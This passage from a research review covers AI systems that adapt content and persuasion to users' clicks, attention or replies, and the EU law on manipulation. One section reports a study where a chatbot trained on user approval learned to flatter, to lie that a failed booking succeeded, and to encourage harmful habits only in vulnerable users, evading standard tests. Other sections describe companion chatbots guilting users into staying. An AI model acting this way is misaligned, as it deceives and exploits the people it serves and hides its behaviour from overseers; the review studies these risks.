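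For each product, software groups the people who have viewed it according to their predicted tastes. A reward model then estimates which of two pictures would get more clicks from a given group, and the generator learns to make pictures for that group. Lu and colleagues report that the method beat earlier ones in both online and offline tests. They personalise for groups because they consider fully one-to-one personalisation too expensive and impractical for services with millions of users.

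Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Design Your Ad*, attempt it anyway, also with data from JD.com. Their dataset covers 1,145,371 users, who each clicked on an average of more than sixteen advertisements. To advertise a bookshelf to someone, the system selects her past clicks on similar products, since a teapot she once clicked on may have little relevance to bookshelves. It also filters out details that seem irrelevant, since she may have clicked on a lipstick because of its pink background but on a bookshelf because of the words "baby grade". A single model then generates both the picture and the text.

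It is hard to test whether this works. For each user, the team hid one advertisement the user had clicked on, had the system generate its own version for the same product, and measured how closely the two matched. Existing similarity measures mostly responded to the product, which was the same in both pictures, so the team trained a new one that mainly compares backgrounds. A close match shows that the system can predict the style of an advertisement the user clicked on, but not that the user would have clicked on the generated version or that the style attracted them to the original.

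| System | Whose clicks it learns from | Who the content is for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Meta | Past Facebook audiences | Anyone who sees the advertisement | Randomised test on advertisers |
| Chen and colleagues, Alibaba | Shoppers in live tests | Anyone who sees the product | Online comparison with human-written titles |
| Lu and colleagues, JD.com | Groups of shoppers | One group | Online and offline comparisons |
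| Xu and colleagues, JD.com | Individual shoppers, pooled in training | One shopper | Similarity to advertisements the shopper clicked on |

The evidence therefore gets weaker as the content gets more personal. The Facebook and Alibaba results show that clicks can improve a generator for a broad audience, but not that making a separate version for each viewer would improve it further.

Companies already generate material for individual users on request. Google Research's *Generative UI* describes experiments in the Gemini app and Google Search in which a model builds a new interactive page for each prompt, such as a maths game for a child. The model works from the user's request instead of a prediction about what will hold her attention. According to PPC Land's *Google's patent to replace your website with an AI page*, a Google patent covers a less direct case, in which someone who had searched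 for laptops for architecture, then for 3D modelling, then for a particular brand could next receive a link to a page that Google's model had built for her from those searches.

### AI video feeds

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, in September 2025, and OpenAI released a competing app called Sora a few days later. Both combined a video generator with a feed that adapted to viewers' behaviour, but the two were only loosely connected. A user wrote a prompt, the generator made a clip, and the feed determined who else saw it. A viewer's behaviour affected which finished clips appeared next, as in a feed of ordinary videos.

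Users partly supplied the missing link between audience reactions and what the generators produced, because they could see which clips were popular and make their own versions. The result depended on the judgement of whoever wrote the next prompt, and the clips were made for a crowd rather than for an individual viewer.

*The Sora feed philosophy* (2025) sets out the principles behind OpenAI's feed. The ranking could use a person's likes, comments, follows, remixes, approximate location and, unless they turned this off, ChatGPT history. Users could also describe in words what they wanted to see. OpenAI said it would favour content likely to inspire people to make something over content that kept them scrolling, and it planned to ask users periodically about their wellbeing. Their answers could have provided rare data on how a feed of generated videos affects its viewers, but OpenAI announced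 in March 2026 that it was closing the app. Meta kept Vibes and began testing a separate app for it in early 2026.

YouTube's Custom Feeds also let viewers type a prompt describing what they want, but the feeds recommend existing videos. YouTube says that refreshing a feed replaces some of its videos, and that anything watched there is added to the viewer's history and may influence the main Home page.

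A feed of generated videos doesn't need to adapt to viewers' behaviour. Google Labs' *Create with Flow* describes Flow TV, a collection of AI-generated clips that people browse with an on-screen remote control. They can change channels themselves and see the prompt behind each clip.

### Google's "My Channel" application

Google has also described a system that would connect the generator directly to a viewer's history. Its patent application, filed in May 2025, became public on 19 November 2026. Ion (2026), in *Google's bizarre TV patent filing could make you the star*, describes a television screen labelled "John's Channel" with four titles made for John, including a crime comedy and an adventure set in space or the future.

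Press accounts of the application list these inputs:

- viewing history and preferred genres;
- demographic information and language;
- context from the device, including its IP address, language settings and GPS coordinates, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Files Patent for AI TV Channel That Clones Your Face* (2026);
- habits, such as watching children's films on Fridays and adult films on Saturdays;
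- photographs or videos of the viewer, and recordings of commands spoken to the television's assistant.

The last group would let the system put the viewer into the story. In one example from the application, a cricket fan who has watched a certain player's highlights appears in the stands, cheering for India. Ion points out that choosing to speak a command into a remote control is different from agreeing to have one's voice recreated for a fictional character. The application also describes possible controls over what personal information the system collects and uses.

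Turning the data into video appears to be simple. Slashdot's *Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel* (2026) reproduces a sample prompt from the application, taken from a report by 404 Media. The prompt instructs a video model to make the user the protagonist. It has slots for the user's characteristics and preferences, with stronger preferences listed first. A separate component inserts advertisements before the video is delivered. *Google wants to launch My Channel, featuring AI-created shows* (Priestley, 2026) reports that AI would create the advertisements too.

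In *Google's Insane TV Patent Filing*, Barmack (2026) says the system would adjust the stream according to the viewer's behaviour, which would make it a closed loop with a generator. He imagines it varying his favourite ski and basketball videos until it finds the combination that keeps him watching. That is his extrapolation, though if Google trained the system to maximise watch time, the training would favour this behaviour. None of the inputs above is a bodily signal. A television company has little need for one while viewing history is cheaper, and in the earlier test of YouTube replays, predicted brain responses did not reliably add anything.

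Google has applied for a patent on this system but has announced no plan to launch it. A patent examiner has issued a final rejection, on the ground that the claims merely combined ideas from earlier patents on AI-customised video, personalised recommendations and advertisement insertion. Google can still amend the application or appeal until March 2027. The rejection has no bearing on whether the system would work, and the examiner's reasoning suggests that other companies had already thought of its parts.

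### The emotional contagion experiment

Clicks and watch time don't measure how a feed makes people feel. Facebook tested a feed's effect on emotions in January 2012, long before it had a text generator, by altering the feeds of 689,003 people for a week. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

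Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. For one group, it hid some of their friends' positive posts, and for another, it hid some of the negative ones. For each person, every such post had the same chance, between 10% and 90%, of being hidden each time they loaded the feed. For control groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random.

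People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand and used negative words slightly more often. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which only an experiment of this size could detect. Kramer and colleagues argued that even an effect this small could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

The experiment showed that changing the feed changed the words people wrote. It is weaker evidence that their feelings changed, because someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back good news out of tact, and a word counter treats "not happy" as positive. Facebook also kept the filter fixed for the week instead of adjusting it to each person's responses, so the experiment doesn't show how far a closed loop could push a person's mood.

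Facebook relied on its general data policy instead of asking participants for specific consent. The experiment caused a public outcry, and the journal published an expression of concern about consent.

### Engagement against what people say they want

Later experiments surveyed people directly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. For ten days, it moved those posts down the feed for some participants and up for others.

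Participants' feelings toward the opposing party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when hostile content was reduced and colder when it was increased. The change in content also affected how angry and sad they said they felt while using the feed. These self-reports are better evidence about feelings than word counts, and the team needed no cooperation from X. But participants had agreed to install an extension that changed their feeds, and some may have noticed the change and guessed its purpose.

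Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared engagement ranking with stated preferences in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In early 2023, 806 Twitter users rated posts from two versions of their own feeds, one ranked by Twitter's engagement algorithm and one in chronological order. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to a political out-group, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones.

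The team then built a third feed from the posts each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but also fewer posts from the other side of politics. Following people's stated preferences could therefore make a feed more pleasant but politically narrower. Nobody used this feed in daily life, so the comparison cannot show whether it would have improved anyone's mood or whether people would have grown bored and left.

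Users in the same experiment slightly preferred the algorithm's choices when they rated posts of all kinds. Its choices conflicted with their preferences on political posts, because people react strongly to political content they would rather not see.

### Do the effects last?

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones for about three months around the 2020 US election. The experiment included 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not change measurably.

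*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned almost 5,000 users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on several issues. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, which suggests that removing an algorithm can have little effect because its earlier influence persists.

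The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. The algorithm therefore continued to affect what they saw, because the chronological feed still drew on the accounts they followed. This resembles the preference shifts in the simulations by Kasirzadeh and Evans and by Carroll, but here at least part of the lasting change was in which accounts people followed. An experiment that only switches off an algorithm can therefore underestimate its earlier effects.

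Leaving a platform entirely had a small effect on mood. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave one of the platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 election, while a comparison group left for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. These averages reflect the combined effect of everything on the platforms, including friends, news and advertisements, and the effects on some people may have been larger. Participants also knew whether they had left, so their expectations could have influenced their answers.

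### What platform data can show about cause

A platform's logs can show that people who watch sad videos late at night use the app more the following week. The videos might cause the heavier use, but loneliness might also cause both. More data would give a more precise estimate of the association without explaining it. Random assignment can rule out loneliness as the cause of a difference between groups, which is why the experiments above are more informative than far larger collections of logs.

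Randomisation is less helpful when the platform's own algorithm decides who sees what. Suppose two advertising texts are equally good, and half the audience clicks on 4% of advertisements while the other half clicks on 2%. If the delivery system sends 70% of text A's showings to the half that clicks more, but 30% of text B's, A will get a click-through rate of 3.4% and B 2.6%. Text A appears much better, although the difference comes entirely from who saw each text. Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this problem divergent delivery.

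It could affect both AdLlama's training and its ten-week test. The two texts in each historical pair had the same targeting settings, but the delivery system may still have found different audiences for them, so the reward model may have learned partly which texts attract a favourable audience. The test randomised advertisers, so AdLlama did cause the higher click-through rate. But the rate may have risen partly because AdLlama's texts reached more people who click readily, and only partly because they persuaded a given person to click.

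If a company keeps retraining one generator on everybody's clicks, clicks from the treatment group change what the control group sees. The two groups become more alike, and the experiment underestimates the effect. The company could avoid this by training a separate generator on each group's clicks and keeping the groups apart for months. It would also have to randomise viewers and ask them how they feel, since two generators that get the same number of clicks could leave their audiences in different moods.

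## Experiments on adaptive persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion experiments measure beliefs more directly than advertising clicks do, because an advertisement can get more clicks without changing anybody's mind. In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a statement, read a message or talk to a language model that argues one side, and then rate the statement again. The results quantify part of Rosenberg's forecast that software that can adjust to a person's reactions will be unusually good at changing minds.

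### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion can work by giving people reasons they are free to examine and reject. Philosophers disagree about what turns persuasion into manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) draws on accounts that define manipulation as influence its target can't see, influence that bypasses reason, or influence that exploits a weakness such as fear or loneliness.

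These accounts disagree about a chatbot that gives only true and relevant reasons for choosing a pension fund, but recommends it because the fund secretly pays the chatbot's operator. If manipulation means hidden influence, this is manipulation, because the customer doesn't know about the payment. If manipulation has to bypass reason, this might not count, since the customer can still weigh the arguments, though without one fact they would want to know. If manipulation means exploiting a weakness, the answer depends on whether the chatbot plays on something like a fear of poverty in old age.

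A companion chatbot that begs a lonely user not to log off could be judged manipulative because it exploits loneliness, or not manipulative because it makes the plea openly.

Shen and colleagues treat these features as matters of degree and don't require all of them. They ask separately whether the influence is wrong, because a chatbot could secretly steer someone toward a goal that is good for them.

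In one experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and some had a profile of the user. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for judging manipulative or persuasive language. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved.

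### Tailoring a message to a profile

Personalisation by an AI system can mean tailoring a message to a profile collected beforehand, adapting to what a person says during the conversation, or learning from which messages changed other people's minds. Only adapting to the person's replies closes the loop within a conversation. A system that relies on a profile alone is open-loop, and one trained on past results may treat everyone alike.

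*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports early tests of automated tailoring on 1,788 people. In one, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as outgoing and reserved, and participants rated which was more effective. Outgoing people leaned toward the one written for them. Among 120 participants, each standard deviation of extraversion went with a preference 0.40 standard deviations stronger. In a repeat with 471 people, the figure was 0.29. Tailoring to openness and conscientiousness also worked in both experiments, but tailoring to agreeableness did not work in either.

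*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar pattern for real political advertisements from Facebook, which people rated as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness to experience.

In a better-known experiment, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assigned 900 people to argue one side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, in a live debate against either another person or GPT-4 (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

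GPT-4 with this information raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with a human who lacked it. In other words, when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The same information did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

The figure of 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 a profile. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the second effect. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was statistically significant (*P* = 0.04), but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) gives a 48.7% gain in odds, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (*P* = 0.07), so the experiment can't show whether the profile helped.

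The larger number is still cited as evidence for personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes it as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data", but does not mention that this persuader was human.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. To test personalisation, the researchers gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also trained the system on personal information such as age and party affiliation. On a 100-point scale of agreement, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. For comparison, models that had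 only been told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points.

### Why estimates of personalisation differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison message. Matz's participants chose between an advertisement written for people like them and one written for their opposites. A preference for the matching advertisement could mean it was unusually good or the other was unusually bad.

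*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared tailored appeals for charitable donations with generic ones. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, but correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one. An experiment that compares only matched and mismatched messages can therefore find a large difference even when tailoring has no advantage over a good generic message.

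The studies also measured different outcomes. People have little at stake when they say which iPhone advertisement is more effective, and they may just like the tone of one of them. Changing an opinion about taxes is harder. Hackenburg's most successful strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction. A good fact may persuade many kinds of people, which would leave less for a profile to add. The models could also learn about people by talking to them, so some of the profile information may have been redundant.

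Finally, small experiments produce imprecise estimates. Salvi's interval runs from slightly reduced odds to more than doubled odds, so it is compatible with a gain as small as Hackenburg's.

Newer models may use personal information better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking personal questions and tailoring messages were associated with slightly larger changes in opinion, with estimates of 0.085 and 0.082. The estimate for calls to action was more than four times as large, at 0.379. These associations may not be causal. For example, a model may ask more questions of people who are friendly and open to persuasion.

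### What conversation adds

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept between 36% and 42% of the immediate change.

At least part of the advantage may come from the number of arguments rather than the model's ability to respond to each person. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and had room for many more arguments than a short message. Across Hackenburg's persuasion strategies, each extra factual claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. If that relationship is causal, about ten extra claims would explain the gap for GPT-4o. One of the models made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information.

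A yoked control would separate the two explanations. Some participants could read a complete conversation that the model had with someone else who started with a similar opinion. They would get the same amount of material, but none of it would be written in response to them.

### A chatbot with access to heart rate and pupil size

At least one experiment has given a chatbot live physiological readings from the people it was trying to persuade. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset with a pulse sensor and eye cameras. Each person had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against opinions they held. In two of them, the chatbot received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest exchange, and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the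 signals. In the other two, it received neither the figures nor these instructions.

During the first two conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot could receive their readings. They rated it 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it did and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. (The team left out three that began from a neutral opinion.)

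The average extra shift was 0.57 on the seven-point scale, or 9.5 points out of 100. This is more than twenty times what personal information added in Hackenburg's experiments, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 18 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

The experiment does not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly, because sensing also changed its style. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question when sensing was on, compared with 92% when it was off, and statements may simply have sounded more convincing than questions. The instruction to adapt could have contributed to the drop in questions.

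In a preliminary test, judges who did not know which version they were reading saw signs of emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the readings and the instruction, and in 38 of 252 when it had only the instruction. The readings therefore affected the wording, but another person's readings, or invented ones, might have affected it just as much. An experiment could test whether accurate sensing matters by giving half the participants' chatbots somebody else's readings, with the same instruction.

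### Training a model on changed minds

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested training on outcomes. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change a person's belief, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's belief the most. The training was similar to that of AdLlama's reward model, but used measured changes in opinion instead of clicks.

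Choosing among replies made two open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The persuasive effect of a small model that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. Training a model to imitate 9,000 especially persuasive conversations had no reliable effect. For commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, choosing among replies added only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may produce more consistent replies, leaving less to choose from.

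The open-source version is a closed loop with a generator, and switching off the reward model shows what the selection step contributes. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from tailoring replies to the individual, because the reward model could have picked replies that work on almost anybody. The replies it picked did contain more factual claims, but only 1.15 more per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would explain little of the improvement. A useful comparison would be a reward model that was given the chatbot's arguments but not the person's replies.

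The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People who weigh an argument carefully can still reach the wrong conclusion if it relies on false claims.

### Training a model on approval

A company might train a model on the thumbs-up that users give to replies they like, which sounds safer than training it on changed beliefs. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated what a model could learn from this signal. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process.

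The model learned to flatter users' political views, however extreme. When it acted as a booking assistant and its booking tool failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users rated it poorly for admitting the error. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rated encouragement highly.

The team then made most of the simulated therapy users independent people who rewarded sound advice. Only 2% were dependent and easily convinced, and they rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. The model learned to encourage those habits in the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice, which was the only way to earn the highest possible reward. It used the users' background information to distinguish the two groups, even when that information did not explicitly say that a user was gullible.

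Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who checks 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users.

Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training data, even up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about the failed booking, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead. This was harder for the filter to flag as harmful, since a good assistant might also question someone's travel plans.

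The simulated users, like those in the recommender simulations, behaved as the researchers had designed them to. The results therefore can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, or whether a chatbot could identify those people from ordinary conversation. Real users might also change their ratings after seeing the consequences. Williams and colleagues did not use real people because repeated rounds of training would have been expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical.

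The training also covered only one or two exchanges at a time. Training on up to ten was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. It remains unclear whether a model could learn a strategy that takes weeks to work.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these chatbots do when someone tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges.

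On five of the six apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's exit, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never used one.

This does not show why the chatbots behave this way. A company could have instructed them to do so, or trained them to increase engagement. Some of the apps also offer characters written by users, who may have wanted a clingy companion.

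The team measured the effect by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. They could then leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, 0 to 100 |
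|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did, but enjoyment did not explain the difference. People who received the hint stayed because they were curious, while the more forceful replies made some people angry enough to write back. The team also read 250 conversations in which people had continued after one of the tactics. In 75% of them, the person repeated, often politely, that they wanted to leave.

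The hint was the most effective tactic. It made people no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did, although they recognised it as more manipulative. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore have little reason to remove it. The hint worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on long acquaintance.

Part of this effect is almost inevitable, because anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to send another message. The extra time averaged less than two minutes, and the participants were new to the chatbot. These experiments can't show whether such replies lead people to use an app more over months.

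Everyone in a group received the same replies. Building a loop that learns which reply delays each user most would be a small technical step, since the app already records how long each person stays.

### People at higher risk

A small average effect can include a large effect on a few people. Suppose a tactic keeps 98% of users for an extra 30 seconds and the other 2% for an extra hour. The average increase is only 1.7 minutes, but the 2% account for about 70% of the added time. De Freitas's results were also uneven. Among people whose chatbot role-played holding them back, the extra time averaged 63 seconds, with a standard deviation of 125. This suggests that many left quickly and a few stayed much longer, though the figures don't show who those few were.

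People who use companion apps heavily may also encounter these tactics more often. In conversation logs from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, but more than half of the longest ones did. Someone who struggles to limit their use may say goodbye after deciding to stop, and the chatbot makes its appeal at that moment. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a small percentage of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis and often received inadequate or potentially harmful replies.

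The experiments by Hackenburg, De Freitas and Wei and their colleagues all recruited adults, and none set out to recruit people with compulsive habits, so their average results shouldn't be applied to children or to people who have trouble stopping. For instance, guilt did not explain why De Freitas's participants stayed, perhaps because they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. A child who has talked to a character every day for months, and believes it will be lonely without them, might respond differently.

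A person's risk also depends on their situation. Shen and colleagues list the user's vulnerability, the difficulty of undoing a decision and the imbalance of power among the factors that make influence worse. A confident adult may be easy to exploit for a few weeks after a bereavement. A system that adapts to replies could detect this change, while a protection based only on age would miss it.

### Does telling people protect them?

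Telling people that a message comes from an AI may do little to make it less persuasive. In one of Matz's experiments, some participants learned that an AI had written the advertisements, and others also learned that it had tailored them to different personalities. People still preferred the advertisement that matched their own personality about as much as before. But the same AI wrote both advertisements in each pair, so the disclosure could have made both less persuasive without changing which one people preferred.

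In Salvi's debates, people who thought they were facing an AI moved further toward their opponent's position than people who thought they were facing a human. This is only a correlation, and some may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were good. But the finding gives no reason to expect that an "AI" label would make people resist persuasion.

Information about an AI's motives looks more useful. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that language models persuade less when people see them as politically biased.

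Halfway through the study, Wei and colleagues told participants about the heart-rate and pupil data. Average persuasiveness ratings fell from 3.24 in the conversation just before the announcement to 1.96 in the one just after it, but opinions moved toward the chatbot's position about as much in the second half as in the first. The announcement always came at the same point, so tiredness or practice could have affected both results. One participant said afterwards that they knew about the sensing but couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with it.

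The strongest protection came from warnings during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 adults asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people toward risky investments. After the third reply, half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could click to see the relevant phrase, how it might be affecting them and which hidden aim it served.

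People without the labels moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, while people with them moved 3.3 points. The labels reduced trust in the chatbot's motives more than they reduced the intention to follow its advice. Even with labels, people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in twenty of their messages. They argued with the content much more often.

It is unclear which part of the warning helped. Smith and colleagues did not separately test a single notice saying "this chatbot may be trying to steer you", which might have worked just as well. Some participants may also have reported less change because they didn't want to admit that a chatbot they had been warned about had influenced them. The experiment did not include an honest chatbot with mistaken labels, so it can't show whether mistaken labels would also make people reject good advice.

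The labels came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. A real product would lack such a plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched those of either researcher.

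## Laws and safeguards applied to three cases

Few companies would disclose how their systems try to influence people unless a law required it. Which laws apply depends on what a system measures, what it is for and where people use it, as three invented cases show.

An anxiety clinic in the European Union lends a patient an EEG headset to use at home. An app estimates how tense she is and generates music to calm her to a level that she and her clinician have agreed on. A shopping company trains a language model on its customers' clicks, without any sensors, to rewrite advertisements so that they attract more clicks. A free video app asks for access to the phone's front camera, estimates the viewer's mood and attention from his face, and picks or generates the next clip to keep him watching, which is the target the operator chose.

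### What applies in December 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules relevant to all three cases. Its provisions take effect in stages, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several of them.

| Provision of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in schools | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
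| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new generators, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties include managing risks, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. A system already on the market when these duties take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, so the video app's operator has a reason to launch before December 2027. It is unclear whether retraining the feed every week would count as a significant change.

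### The ban on harmful manipulation

The manipulation ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
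4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) set out how the European Commission interprets each condition, but they do not bind the courts.

The Commission reads "purposefully" broadly enough to cover manipulation that nobody intended. A system can fall under the ban if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback, as Williams and colleagues' model did with simulated users. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions.

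The clinic's app is the easiest of the three cases. The Commission accepts even subliminal techniques in psychological treatment if the clinic follows the law and medical standards and the patient explicitly consents.

Personalised advertising isn't manipulative in itself either. The advertising system could still break the ban if, for example, it learned from clicks to make false claims that led people into ruinous loans. An exaggerated advertisement for shoes, however, is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social and economic situation.

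It is harder to say whether the video feed is legal, because the Commission gives examples of both permitted and potentially illegal systems. A music service is allowed to detect its listeners' moods and recommend matching songs, as long as it avoids playing them too many depressing ones. A companion app may be illegal if it makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour that could seriously harm them. A feed that takes up twenty minutes of an adult's Sunday is more like the music service, while one that keeps a depressed teenager awake until three every morning is more like the companion app.

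To decide whether harm is significant, authorities can consider how severe and lasting it is, whether it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are. They normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, but the Commission lets them consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. Warning the viewer would not necessarily protect the operator, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

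### Reading emotions at work, at school and at home

The AI Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The European Commission counts EEG, heartbeat, eye movements and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of a text. The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly, but the term excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

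The law bans employers and schools from using emotion recognition except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that gave its staff the clinic's app to relieve stress would probably break this ban, because the Commission limits therapeutic use to certified medical devices and excludes general stress monitoring. The ban doesn't affect the patient's own use. It also doesn't apply to someone watching the video feed at home, but a school that required pupils to watch its lessons through the feed's app would break it, because the Commission treats inferring students' interest and attention as emotion recognition.

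That example also matters for the feed's use at home, where the operator might argue that its software doesn't recognise emotions. Under the guidelines, noting that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that they are happy is. The operator could say that its network predicts watch time directly from the camera image, without labelling an emotion. The Commission's treatment of attention weakens this argument, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

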